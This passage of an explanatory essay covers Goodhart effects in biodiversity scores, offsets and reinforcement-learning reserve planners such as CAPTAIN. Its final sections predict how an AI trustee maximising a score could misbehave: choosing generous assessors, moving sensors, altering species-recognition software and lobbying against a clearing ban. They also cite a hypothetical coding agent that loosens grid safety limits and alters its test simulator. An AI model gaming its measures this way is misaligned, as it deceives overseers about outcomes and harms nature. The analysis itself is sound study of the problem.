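Governments instead kept the area target and raised it. Rainforest Rescue's *International community on the verge of failing to protect biodiversity*, a campaign group's account of the treaty secretariat's interim assessment, says governments are unlikely to reach 30% by 2030. A government short of time has even more reason to choose the desert for protection.

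### A score for extinction risk

Barnes and colleagues point to the Red List Index as a measure that comes closer to what conservation is for. The IUCN's Red List sorts species by their risk of extinction. The index gives each species a score from 0 to 5, with 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for extinct. It then combines the scores:

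index = 1 − (sum of all scores) / (5 × number of species)

The Red List Index is 1 if every species is of Least Concern and 0 if all are extinct. Suppose a country has 100 species, of which 50 are of Least Concern (scored 0 each), 20 Near Threatened (1), 15 Vulnerable (2), 10 Endangered (3) and 5 Critically Endangered (4). The scores add up to 20 + 30 + 30 + 20 = 100. If all 100 species were extinct, they would score 5 each, or 500 in total, so the index is 1 − 100/500 = 0.8. If one Vulnerable species recovers enough to become Near Threatened, the index rises to 0.802.

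Calculating a trend requires assessing the same species at least twice. The index therefore covers only a few well-studied groups, such as birds, mammals, amphibians and corals. Its compilers leave out species with too little data and try to ignore changes that come only from better information.

The ecologist Adrian Newton warned in 2011 that Goodhart's law could apply to this index too. As long as nobody is trying to raise it, a rise in the index for birds suggests that their habitats are recovering, which should help other wildlife. If governments make the index a target, they may concentrate on the species it includes, for example by breeding a few rare birds in captivity. A rise in the index would then be weak evidence that beetles or fungi were recovering.

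The categories also create an incentive to work on borderline cases. Moving a species from Vulnerable to Near Threatened raises the index as much as moving one from Critically Endangered to Endangered, and may be far cheaper. The index also doesn't change when a species declines within its category. Under one of the IUCN's criteria, a species is Vulnerable if its population has fallen by 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and Endangered if it has fallen by 50%, so a fall of 49% scores the same as a fall of 30%.

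Nobody seems to have tested Newton's prediction directly since then. The index is probably harder to distort than area, because specialists assess species against published criteria, and a minister can't improve a species' category just by declaring a new protected area. It is also slow, since years can pass between assessments. The 2022 framework uses the index as an official indicator alongside protected area, so better evidence may come as governments try to improve both.

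### Why more species can be worse

A simpler alternative is species richness, the number of species in a place. Fletcher, Green and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* that only habitat-based measures are more common in offset policies, but they give three reasons not to rely on species richness.

Species richness, the number of species recorded at a site, is an unreliable measure of change. The count depends on how large an area surveyors search and how long they spend there. It also responds faster to arrivals than to losses, because one individual of a new species raises the count, but every individual of an existing species has to disappear before it falls. Richness can therefore hold steady or rise while most populations shrink.

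Species richness ignores which species are present. On an abandoned farm in north-east England, trees and shrubs grew back over 33 years, as the people restoring woodland there had hoped. The numbers of woodland bird species and individuals increased, but total bird richness fell because farmland birds left. An agent rewarded for richness would have had reason to stop the woodland from returning.

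Finally, species richness is a poor guide to whether species will survive, since it counts a single stray bird as much as a thriving population. Fletcher and colleagues illustrate this with bird surveys covering 25 square kilometres of Ghana. Low-yield farms had more species than high-yield ones, but growing the same amount of food on low-yield farms across the whole region would leave almost half the bird species with populations at least 50% below what they would be without farming. Farming less land at high yields and leaving the rest as forest would leave no species in that position, as long as somebody protects the spared forest.

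Fletcher and colleagues recommend tracking the abundance of individual species, especially those that a project is meant to help. This costs more, but they point out that surveyors often already collect the information and then throw it away.

### An agent that chooses reserves

*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes CAPTAIN, an AI system that chooses which areas to protect. CAPTAIN learned by reinforcement learning, the same general method as the Lake Malawi agent, in a simulated landscape divided into cells. Plants or animals reproduce, spread and die in these cells while human disturbance increases and the climate changes. At each step, the agent observes which species live where and spends part of a fixed budget on protecting cells. Protection reduces human disturbance in a cell but does not stop climate change.

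The designers can change the reward, so they tested what happens when an agent pursues area. Across 250 simulations, an agent rewarded for preventing extinctions protected 26% more species than random choice did. An agent rewarded for maximising area bought the cheapest cells. It protected 27.6% more cells than random choice did, but lost 13.6% more species on average. The results varied so much that the extra losses were not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that maximising area was no better for wildlife than choosing at random.

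The simulation's designers assumed, plausibly, that land costs more where people disturb it more. The area-maximising agent therefore bought the land that least needed protection, much as Barnes and colleagues describe governments doing.

CAPTAIN performs well when its reward is based on extinctions. It beat Marxan, the most widely used planning software, in 64% of simulations when it chose all its reserves at once, and in 77% when both programs added reserves one at a time. Its developers also tested both programs on maps of 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, aiming to protect at least 10% of every species' range. CAPTAIN achieved this in 68% of attempts and Marxan in at most 2%. The developers ran these comparisons themselves and had to adapt Marxan, which normally minimizes the cost of meeting a target, to work within a fixed budget.

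CAPTAIN succeeded partly because it chose areas that complement each other rather than just the cells with the most species, since ten rich cells may all contain the same ones. Repeated surveys also helped. With a survey at every step, the agent protected about 25% more species than random choice, even though the surveys recorded only which species were present and contained the sort of errors volunteers make. With one perfect survey at the start, it protected only 20% more.

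### What the reward counts as recovery

Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, adapted CAPTAIN to choose land for restoration. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = carbon weight × carbon gain + biodiversity weight × biodiversity score + cost weight × savings

When the designers gave biodiversity no weight, 30% of the simulated species moved to a lower risk category. When they gave it any weight, even a quarter of the weight on carbon, 71% to 76% did. An agent can badly neglect something its reward leaves out, even when protecting it would take little away from the agent's other goals.

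The biodiversity score depends on the share of each species' population that lives in restored cells, with a weight that rises from 1 for Least Concern to 64 for Critically Endangered. This share also rises when members of the species die outside those cells. If 30 of a species' 100 plants grow in restored cells and 50 of the others die, the share rises from 30% to 60%. The agent has little chance to exploit this because it can only remove disturbance, but the same formula would be risky for an agent that could also decide where people build.

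The rule for changing a species' risk category is generous too. A species drops two categories if the restored cells it occupies make up between 25% and 50% of its natural range, so a Critically Endangered plant can become Vulnerable. Another rule raises the risk if the species' range shrinks. Assessors for the real Red List would need evidence about the species' population or range, and would not lower its category just because part of its range had been restored. Some of the improvement in these simulations therefore reflects how much habitat the agent selected.

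### 583 species on the New Zealand seabed

*Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, November 2026) tested new ways of training CAPTAIN on data about 583 seabed species around New Zealand. The agent could protect 17,000 cells, about 4% of the map. It used maps of where each species could live now and under one future climate, plus each species' current risk category and sensitivity to disturbance.

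The researchers compared two main training methods. Evolution strategies makes many slightly different copies of the agent and adjusts the agent towards the copies that score best over a whole run. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works out which individual choices helped. A variant of PPO learns the range of possible results, not only the average. The table gives the projected number of species in each category at the end. Its last column applies the Red List Index formula to those numbers, counting no species as extinct.

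| Method | Least Concern | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 | 0.855 |
| Evolution strategies, 1,000 cells at a time | 532 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 | 0.968 |
| Evolution strategies, 50 cells at a time | 545 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.980 |
| PPO, 50 cells at a time | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0.973 |
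| PPO with range of results | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.977 |
| The same, trained on its worst quarter of runs | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0.979 |

Without protection, the model projects that 102 species would be Vulnerable or worse. The plans reduce this to between 11 and 27. Choosing cells in smaller batches made more difference than the training method, probably because the agent can account for the species it has already covered before it picks the next batch. PPO's main advantage was that it trained in about 19 hours, while evolution strategies took 58.

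Quintero Ossa and colleagues state that these categories are the model's projections and that its steps don't correspond to years. They don't give the exact rule for changing a species' category, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on a generous rule like the one in the restoration study. Checking the projections would require protecting parts of the seabed and then surveying them for years.

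The test was also a weak check of how the methods handle bad luck. The researchers varied the pattern of disturbance ten times, and each method produced the same counts every time. The disturbances were mild, and the test used only one climate scenario. The researchers trained the agent on the worst quarter of runs to make it more cautious, but those runs were hardly worse than the rest. They concluded that this training did not help.

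### Similar scores, different reserves

The variant of PPO that learns the range of results has an index of 0.977 and ordinary PPO has 0.973, but the areas they chose differed by 48%. The variant's plan also differed by 48% from the one that evolution strategies produced with batches of 50. The plans mostly overlapped where the most endangered species live, because those species dominate the reward, and differed in the habitat chosen for species at lower risk.

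The score therefore leaves much of the plan undetermined. Two maps with nearly equal scores could close different fishing grounds and protect different corals, worms or sponges that are not among the 583 species. Some of the difference between maps may also be chance, because the researchers trained each version only once and could not check how much a method's map would change with retraining.

The restoration study gives an idea of how much such plans can vary. It ran CAPTAIN 30 times on data from South America's Atlantic Forest, filling gaps with different random guesses each time. The areas chosen by the carbon-focused agent overlapped by 94% between runs, but those chosen by the biodiversity-focused agent by only 74%. Adding random errors to the cost and carbon data reduced the lowest overlap to 51%.

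The same thing can happen outside CAPTAIN. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to set fishing quotas in a simple simulation where they knew the best policy. The agent's total reward was indistinguishable from that policy's, but it set slightly lower quotas and kept more fish in the sea. This difference was harmless, but the reward didn't guarantee that it would be.

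Having several equally good plans can also be useful, because people can choose between them using considerations that the score leaves out. University of Cambridge's *Support local people to protect world's nature, new report urges* describes three approaches to protecting 30% of the planet, each putting a different aspect of nature first. The approaches would affect different numbers and groups of people. People don't see such choices if a planner shows only its highest-scoring map.

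### A tool for advising people

Silvestro and colleagues, who developed CAPTAIN, wrote in 2022 that AI "should not replace human judgment". According to the New Zealand study, such tools should inform people's decisions about what to protect and in what order. The study also notes that the model leaves out the legal and political work of creating a reserve.

It also leaves out most of what local people know. *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, by Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, proposes adding residents' views to the reward. Residents would compare alternative plans, mark places such as hunting grounds or sacred sites, or describe their concerns in words. The agent would then revise its plan. To stop a majority from overriding a small group, it would try to raise the satisfaction of the group the plan serves worst,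 rather than average satisfaction.

This is still a proposal, and the makers plan to test the software first on language models playing residents, though they stress that this must never replace consulting real residents. Real residents could catch many mistakes that a map can't show, such as a reserve boundary that cuts a village off from its water, and might notice that a species has vanished from a place where, according to the model, it lives. But the new part of the reward would measure what people want, so a seabed worm missing from the data would still count only if somebody knew about it and cared enough to mention it.

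## What the cases share and where they differ

In several of the cases so far, whoever profits from a high nature score also has some say in producing it.

| Case | Score | Who computes it | Who gains from a high score | What went wrong | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wetland banks | Credits for acres, condition or function | Assessors, using methods that regulators accept | Bank owners, who sell the credits | Improving old marshes earned credit without replacing lost acres | Strong for area, weak for function |
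| Victoria | Predicted gain in habitat hectares | Assessors, using the state's tables | Landholders, who sell the credits | Most of the offset area was woodland that hardly anyone was clearing | Good for woody cover, weak for condition |
| New South Wales, 2005 policy | Area and 14 habitat attributes | State officials | Developers, who need smaller offsets | The forecast rate of loss was about four times too high | Fair, though without matched sites |
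| Ambatovy mine | Hectares of forest saved | The mining company | The company, which had lenders to satisfy | Little in forest area, but local families bore much of the cost | Strong for forest cover at one mine |
| England's metric | Biodiversity units | Ecologists, whom developers usually pay | Landowners selling units, and developers creating habitat | The score favours quick, easy habitats and tracks insects poorly | Firm calculations, small field studies |
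| English housing estates | Features required by the planning permission | Developers propose them and councils approve | Developers | About half the features were missing | One audit of 42 estates, from before the 10% rule |
| China's GEP | Money value of ecosystem services | Local governments | Officials under appraisal | A bigger fish catch can raise the value while stocks fall | Follows from the accounting, with no documented manipulation |
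| Lake Malawi agent | Borrowed prices per hectare | The simulation | The agent, through its reward | The agent mainly added buildings | One small simulated area |
| Protected-area targets | Percentage of land or sea | Governments | Governments | Reserves tend to be on remote land under little threat | Strong on location, weak on whether targets caused it |

### Which failures come from pursuing the score

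The main problem with England's metric, ecosystem-service values and the American exchange rate between new and improved wetland was that the score did not measure what it was supposed to. In Australia, wrong baselines did the most harm, and they also explain how North Carolina paid for the same wetland twice. Ponds and hedgehog gaps are missing from English housing estates because developers did not provide what they had promised.

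Only some of these are Goodhart effects. A score that never tracked its goal well is just a bad measure, and this is partly true of England's metric. In *No consistent relationship found between habitat scores determined using the Biodiversity Metric*, Hawkins, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2022) compared the scores with the presence of species of conservation priority and found no consistent relationship. Such a score would mislead even a planner who only wanted to describe the countryside. The Goodhart effect begins when a manager clears away thistles and bare ground to raise the score.

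Baselines can fail in both ways. A developer negotiating an inflated forecast is an example of adversarial Goodhart. When a buyer looks for the cheapest credits and finds the owners who would have kept their trees anyway, the search selects the worst errors in the baseline. An honest regulator can also misjudge a baseline when no one is pursuing a score.

Any objective that awards its score before the work is finished would fail if promises were broken. It would also fail if nobody recorded losses, such as illegal clearing in Victoria or the filling of a marsh outside the Clean Water Act.

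### The worldwide record

The most systematic survey of results is *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under “no net loss” policies* (zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues, 2019). Its search of English-language, peer-reviewed work published since 2003 found 15,715 articles, of which only 32 reported the actual outcomes of a no net loss policy. Those 32 studies came from five countries and covered at least 300,000 hectares of offsets, about 2% of the known offset area worldwide.

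The studies covered 48 policies or individual offsets. Seventeen achieved no net loss, 15 did not, and eight achieved it on some measures but not others. The researchers could not judge the remaining eight, mostly because the studies reported only whether people had complied with the rules.

All the successes came from creating or restoring habitat, and all but one involved wetland habitats or species. About two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests, but none of the four forest studies found a success, and neither did any of the six studies of avoided-loss offsets. The Ambatovy evaluation, published three years later, is an important exception to both findings.

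The successes also depend heavily on using area as the measure. Seven of the 12 programmes that zu Ermgassen and colleagues could judge met the goal, and the studies of all seven measured hectares of habitat. Three other programmes, which all relied mainly on protecting existing habitat, failed on the same measure. Protection can't add hectares, so this measure was bound to favour creation and restoration.

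Seven of the 11 individual projects whose offset was larger than the damaged site met the goal on every measure, compared with only two of the 12 with smaller or equal offsets. This gives some support for requiring large offsets, but part of the difference is arithmetic, because the researchers compared sites of different sizes by multiplying the density of animals or plants by the area. A replacement stream with half as many insects per square metre therefore passes if it is more than twice as big. More insects overall may be a real gain, but they could all belong to a few common species. On average, habitat quality tended to be lower at the offset sites than at the sites they replaced.

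Results were worse for whole regions than for programmes, probably because programme records leave out exempt and illegal damage. Three of the four regional studies found a net loss of habitat. In Florida, mitigation banks restored 58,575 hectares between 2001 and 2011, yet the state's wetlands shrank by about 5,600 hectares a year.

Compliance ranged from 4% to 75%, though each study defined it differently. Even high compliance would not show that the offsets worked, because the required standard is another proxy. Levrel, Scemama and Vaissière (2017), in *Should We Be Wary of Mitigation Banking?*, cite a finding that 98.7% of American wetland banks met the government's ecological criteria, but they found very few field studies of what the banks had produced. In one, researchers judged that a quarter of the area of 12 Ohio banks was not wetland. Half of those banks were less than four years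 old, so some of that land may have become wetland later.

### Compared with parks and payments

The best defence of offsets is that other conservation tools also achieve less than people assume. In their later review, Maron and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which conservation actions improved matters in about two-thirds of cases, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Protected areas prevented deforestation on about 10% of their land over 37 years in Costa Rica, and on 10.5% over 30 years in Queensland. Worldwide, they helped about a quarter of the waterbird populations studied, while a similar share declined. Payments for ecosystem services reduce deforestation overall, but some careful evaluations found no effect on forest cover.

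Few parks or payment schemes promise a specific amount of extra nature, so a modest benefit counts as a success, whereas an offset fails if it doesn't fully match a known loss. Forest carbon credits, which companies buy to make up for their emissions, have a similarly exact goal and poor record. Maron and colleagues report that independent evaluations commonly find shortfalls of 75% or more. Offsets may therefore look unusually bad partly because their goal makes failure easy to see, which helps anyone trying to improve them.

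The same review contains the main objection to this defence. A park that achieves less than its founders hoped is a wasted opportunity, but when an offset falls short, someone has already destroyed the habitat it was supposed to replace, perhaps with a permit that officials would have refused had they foreseen the shortfall.

Suppose that protecting 100 hectares of forest prevents the clearing of 10. If the forest becomes a park, the country ends up with 10 more hectares than it otherwise would have. If it is used as an offset that allows a developer to clear 20 hectares, the country ends up with 10 fewer, provided the regulator would have refused the development without the offset. If the regulator would have approved the development anyway, the offset adds the same 10 hectares as the park. The comparison between offsets and parks therefore depends on whether offsets make approval more likely.

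### Do offsets license damage?

Critics call offsets a "licence to trash" because they may win permission for projects that would otherwise be refused. The most detailed support comes from Sinclair's (2018) doctoral thesis, *The Role of Social Factors in Complex Decision-Making Processes*, which is based partly on interviews with people involved in environmental impact assessments in South Africa. Developers must complete these studies of likely damage before the government decides on a project.

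Without offsets, a developer often had to avoid sensitive habitat to win approval. The interviewees said the possibility of an offset let developers bargain over that habitat instead. One specialist said that offering an offset "was opening the doors to negotiation". People arguing for the environment reported having to accept deals that would not have been possible before, in exchange for offsets that then failed.

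In theory, a project should not go ahead if nobody can provide a suitable offset. Officials did sometimes refuse projects for that reason, including a river crossing that would have damaged swamp forest. In other cases they accepted a new design or a cash payment. They seldom required offsets from farmers, because buying a second farm for conservation could cost far more than the farmer would gain from the development. Sinclair did not review how many offsets went ahead or how good they were, so the interviews show how participants understood the bargaining, but not how much habitat was lost through it.

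Offsets can also discourage damage by making it expensive. A developer may drop a plan before applying, and then no official record shows the benefit. Maron and colleagues cite a study in which developers used software to see how different layouts would change what they owed. The plans they submitted did substantially less damage than their first ones.

Two studies looked for an overall effect of offsetting on clearing or approvals. In New South Wales, Gibbons and colleagues detected no significant change in deforestation after offsetting began. In Florida, Levrel and colleagues found that the number of wetland permits did not rise between 2008 and 2015, when mitigation banks were replacing developers' own mitigation projects across the country. Regulators refused 2.6% of applications in 2009 and 1.2% in 2015. Levrel and colleagues did not consider this change significant and concluded that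 banking does not seem to make development easier.

The Florida result is weak evidence about offsets in general. Developers there already had to compensate for damage, so the study compares one kind of offset with another. It has no control group, and the study period began during a housing crash, when fewer people wanted to build. Wetlands shrank slightly faster in the areas where banks could sell credits (1.26% over ten years, against 1.05% for the whole state), but towns were also growing faster there. In New South Wales, offsets may have deterred about as much clearing as they encouraged.

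The interviews and the statistics don't necessarily conflict. If officials approved a few projects in swamp forests or ancient woods that they would once have refused, a state's yearly clearing total might not visibly change, but the harm could be great because these habitats are the hardest to replace. A large increase in total clearing looks unlikely on this evidence, but the loss of particular irreplaceable places is quite plausible, and researchers have hardly measured it.

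### The score or the people who use it

A rival explanation is that the interests of developers and regulators are to blame. *The politics of influence in biodiversity offsetting* (Barral, Ghosh and Corbera, 2025) reviews research on how those interests affect the rules. Industries lobby over which projects need offsets. Developers then negotiate over how to measure the damage, and often prefer metrics that understate harm or overstate gains. Understaffed regulators hand monitoring to firms and charities with their own interests. Politics can also change the goal. In 2016 the US Fish and Wildlife Service set out a policy based on net gain, but the government withdrew it soon after a new president took office.

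Maron and colleagues point out that researchers identified most of the remedies more than a decade ago. If ignorance were the main obstacle, offsets should have improved more than they have. One proposed reason for the slow progress is that the affected industries organise against any government that tries to charge developers the full cost of their damage. But governments have learned some lessons. France used experience from abroad to add a no-net-loss requirement, rules on equivalence and a public register to a decades-old law.

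The errors in the baselines can test this explanation. If forecasters were merely ignorant, they should underestimate future losses about as often as they overestimate them, but the Australian forecasts erred heavily towards steep decline, which reduces developers' costs. The test isn't perfect, because conservationists' fears push the estimates the same way. But interests also explain the exemptions in England and the lowering of Victoria's goal, which flaws in a metric can't explain.

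Self-interest can't explain every failure. Nobody stood to profit from the buildings in the Lake Malawi simulation, or from the cheap reserves that CAPTAIN selected when its designers rewarded it for protecting more area. The English ecologists who judged photographs had no client to please either, yet they often scored good meadows too low.

A strong financial interest in the result does not guarantee failure either. Owners of American wetland mitigation banks make money from credits, yet most of their new wetland would not have existed without the banks. Perhaps because it had lenders to satisfy, Ambatovy's owner chose a cautious forecast of forest loss, although a steeper one would have let it claim more benefit from its offset.

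Interests and scores also make each other's faults worse. In South Africa, Sinclair found that people treated scientific requirements as negotiating positions, partly because offsets were hard to understand. A simpler unit would reduce the room for argument but omit more of what makes a site valuable. zu Ermgassen (2022), in *Hard questions, concrete solutions*, suggests this difficulty may be basic, because markets and ecosystems require people to treat nature in contradictory ways. Trading is easiest when all units are alike, but two marshes seldom are. Regulators can resist some of the pressure to make units uniform. Levrel and colleagues report that the United States gained more types of wetland credit as banking grew, though this does not prove that the wetlands themselves stayed varied.

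The two explanations predict different results for an AI trustee with no stake in development. If interests cause most of the failures, such a trustee should do much better than past schemes even if it used the same score, because it would gain nothing from a lenient exemption or a missing pond. If the score causes most of them, it should do no better, and could do worse by pursuing the score more thoroughly.

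The cases suggest that removing the stake would help most with exemptions and enforcement, and least with deciding what to plant or protect. The effect on baselines is harder to predict, because a trustee that makes its own forecasts has a stake in them. Developers would still have reason to lobby whoever chose the trustee's objective and supplied its data.

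## Goodhart effects to expect from an AI trustee for nature

Whether an AI trustee helps nature by raising a score depends partly on the kind of errors in the score and what the score leaves out.

### When a high score means a good wood

Suppose a trustee is choosing woods to buy, and each wood has a score that is partly wrong:

score = true value + error

Assume that true value and error both follow a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) and have nothing to do with each other. A wood that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 1.5, because half of the variation between scores is error. The general rule is:

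expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Searching more woods still finds a better one on average, although the score overstates its value by more. The best-scoring of 10 woods has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3, and for the best of a million they are 6.9 and 3.4.

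Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. They prove that it holds for bell-curve errors even when error and true value are correlated, provided true value varies more than error. Among the highest-scoring woods, the score becomes almost useless for telling one wood from another, but expected true value keeps rising with the score.

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small but a few are enormous. A misplaced decimal point or a price borrowed from a very different marsh could cause an enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail than it does, then as the required score keeps rising, the woods that pass eventually become no better on average than woods chosen at random.

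The table shows how this happens. Its last column uses a common heavy-tailed curve, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected true value with bell-curve errors | Expected true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, a wood that scores 20 almost certainly does so because of one huge error unrelated to the wood's quality, so the trustee would do better to buy the wood that scores 3.

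Nobody seems to have measured which nature scores have heavy-tailed errors. A habitat score with a maximum of 100 can't be wrong by thousands of points. Money values and forecasts have no such limit, and some of their known errors are very large, such as those in Victoria's official gains for avoided loss. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two programs that score the answers of language models, but that doesn't show whether scores for habitats such as marshes have them.

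Both papers also show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the errors are related to true value. Suppose surveyors judge excellent and terrible woods perfectly but make large mistakes about ordinary ones. The very highest scores then go to ordinary woods, even if the mistakes follow a bell curve. The outcome is worse still if the largest errors occur at the worst sites, as when a tree count gives too high a score to a close-planted timber crop. In an example of this sort, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that pursuing the score drives expected true value towards its minimum.

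### When the score leaves something out

An error-free score can still omit things that matter. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where several valuable features compete for a limited resource and an agent pursues an objective that counts only some of them. They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every feature outside the objective ends up at its minimum, because any resource still supporting it could have gone towards the score.

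The paper illustrates the model with four features of a website, but the same numbers work for a nature reserve. The features could be trees, flowers, beetles and fungi, none of which can fall below zero. The reserve's true value is the sum of the four, and its resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. An intact reserve might have 5 of each, for a true value of 20. If the score counts only trees and flowers, the agent raises each to about 7.1 and lets beetles and fungi fall to zero. The score rises from 10 to 14.1 while the true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

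If the site instead starts as a degraded field with 1 of each feature, the same agent with the same score raises the true value from 4 to 14.1. An incomplete score may therefore be good enough for restoring a wheat field but disastrous for managing an ancient wood.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further assumptions to prove that an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. Pushing the world too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The objective must also stay fixed while the agent pursues it to the limit. Real ecosystems don't fit the model exactly. It assumes that more of one feature always leaves less room for the others, but in a wood, more old trees usually mean more fungi.

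Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider what happens as the agent becomes more competent. They study objectives that reward outcomes however the agent achieves them. An incompetent agent with a bad objective of this kind does little damage, since it rarely achieves anything. A very capable agent can reach extreme outcomes that nobody thought to rule out. They calculate a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

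information needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is a fully capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If *D* is 2 bits and *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2 billion bits. The text of a hundred-page metric manual contains a few million bits.

Those figures are only illustrative, and the proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others. This is a strong assumption, since an ecologist who has seen the harm from draining one marsh can guess what draining the next would do. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. They also assume that the designer never revises the objective.

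A more hopeful result in the same paper is that, under mild conditions, an agent with limited capabilities and a suitable imperfect objective can do better than one with no information. A modest program might therefore do good by pursuing a habitat score that would be dangerous for a stronger program to pursue. The theory doesn't specify the level of capability at which the score becomes dangerous, and nobody has found that level for a nature score.

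### What to expect, and how to check

The models above and the earlier cases suggest six things that would go wrong if an AI trustee had £10 million a year to spend on land and habitat, and instructions to raise a published nature score as far as it could. Nobody appears to have tested a deployed AI trustee for nature for these problems, so each prediction below includes the evidence that would count against it.

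### Cheap habitat displaces rare habitat

An AI trustee maximising its score should rank projects by units gained per pound. Under England's metric, turning a hectare of wheat into neutral grassland gains 4.69 units, while turning it into calcareous grassland, which is rarer, gains 0.77. If both cost £20,000 a hectare, £1 million buys about 234 units of the first or 38 of the second. Calcareous grassland would have to cost less than a sixth as much per hectare to gain as many units per pound. English landowners' early offers are consistent with this calculation.

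Stronger optimisation should make the resulting habitat more uniform. A score that adds up hectares gives the hundredth meadow as much credit as the first, so a better planner concentrates on one habitat until rising prices make another cheaper. The effect on existing rare habitat depends on the score. England's metric makes an old wood expensive to destroy, so the main harm would be the trustee's failure to create new rare habitat. The Lake Malawi price list put higher prices on buildings than on trees, so an agent following it could gain by felling trees.

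The prediction is wrong if a trustee with a free choice of projects creates rare habitats about as often as ecologists who have the same budget but no score to raise. It is probably the safest of the six predictions, because it follows almost directly from the formula.

### Safe land gets protected first

Land under threat usually costs more because other buyers want it. Suppose £1 million buys either 2,000 hectares of remote hillside with a 1% risk of clearing over twenty years or 200 hectares of lowland forest with a 40% risk. Protecting the hillside saves 20 hectares on average, and protecting the forest saves 80. A trustee that scores its choices by area protected will choose the hillside because it is ten times larger.

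The CAPTAIN agent chose cheap, little-threatened land in simulation when its designers rewarded it for area, and governments have tended to do the same. Better data would make the problem worse, because a trustee rewarded for area could then find the cheapest and least threatened land in the country.

A trustee rewarded for the area it protects is likely to buy land that was in little danger of being lost. Researchers could test this prediction by tracking similar land that the trustee did not buy. If that land disappears as fast as the region's other habitat, the trustee was protecting places that needed it, and the prediction is wrong. The prediction also fails if the trustee's objective rewards prevented losses instead of area, but measuring prevented losses requires a forecast of what would have been lost without the trustee.

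### Forecasts of decline grow pessimistic

Developers' interests help explain why Australian offset rules assumed such steep declines, but a trustee could make the same error without pressure from them. Suppose twenty reasonable computer models put the risk to a forest at between 1% and 8%, and the true figure is 3%. A trustee that keeps the model under which its plans score best will keep the one that predicts 8%. Selecting models this way overstates the risk even if the trustee falsifies nothing. A trustee able to try twenty thousand models would find a more extreme forecast.

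If the government banned clearing across the district, the trustee's protected forests would be just as safe, but its credit for protecting them would fall to almost nothing. An agent that advised the government and cared only about this score would therefore have a reason to oppose the ban.

This prediction applies only if the objective counts gains against a forecast and the trustee can influence that forecast. It would be wrong if the trustee's recorded forecasts of loss were too low about as often as too high, compared with later losses on similar unprotected land.

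### Measurements drift upwards

Changing how a meadow is measured can cost less than improving it. Some assessors consistently give higher scores than others, so a trustee that hires its own assessors could raise its total by choosing the generous ones. It might learn to do this just by noticing which firms' surveys tend to report high scores.

More capable agents would have more ways to raise a metric without improving what it is meant to measure. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A trustee that controlled its own sensors could similarly move wildlife cameras to places where animals already gather, or adjust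 the software that identifies species in the pictures.

A blind survey would be a good way to test whether the trustee influences the official scores. Assessors whom the trustee neither chose nor paid could rescore some of its sites and comparable sites it doesn't manage. If the official scores were no more inflated at the trustee's sites than at the others, there would be little reason to suspect its influence.

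### Unscored life declines

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts that an agent optimizing an incomplete objective will sacrifice what the objective leaves out. Two cases fit this prediction. On some English grasslands, managers can raise the score by removing insect habitat, and the CAPTAIN agent neglected species when its reward left out biodiversity.

Early improvements to a degraded site probably help most species, whether or not the score counts them, because there is plenty of room for all of them. Once those improvements run out, a stronger optimiser can raise the score further only by taking space, water or money from whatever the score omits. A trustee could therefore look successful for several years before the harm began.

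Surveys of groups outside the score, such as fungi or soil animals, would test the prediction. It is wrong if those groups keep doing as well as the scored ones long after the easy gains are over, which is quite possible where both depend on the same habitat.

### Other agents exploit the score

Sellers who know the trustee's buying rule know what to produce. Landowners could use their own AI agents to search thousands of management plans for the one that earns the most units at the least cost, including plans that the metric overrates. The errors that reach the trustee would then be skewed in the sellers' favour rather than random. Sellers could also exploit known gaps, such as by selling one wetland's services twice, as happened in North Carolina, or by getting planning permission purely to create a threat on paper.

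A stronger trustee might be better at detecting a duplicate sale or a sham planning application. However, if its only objective is the official score, it has no reason to refuse a unit that satisfies the rules but does nothing for wildlife. Sellers' agents would improve too, so it is hard to say who would gain. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversaries out of their model but expect AI systems to face them in practice.

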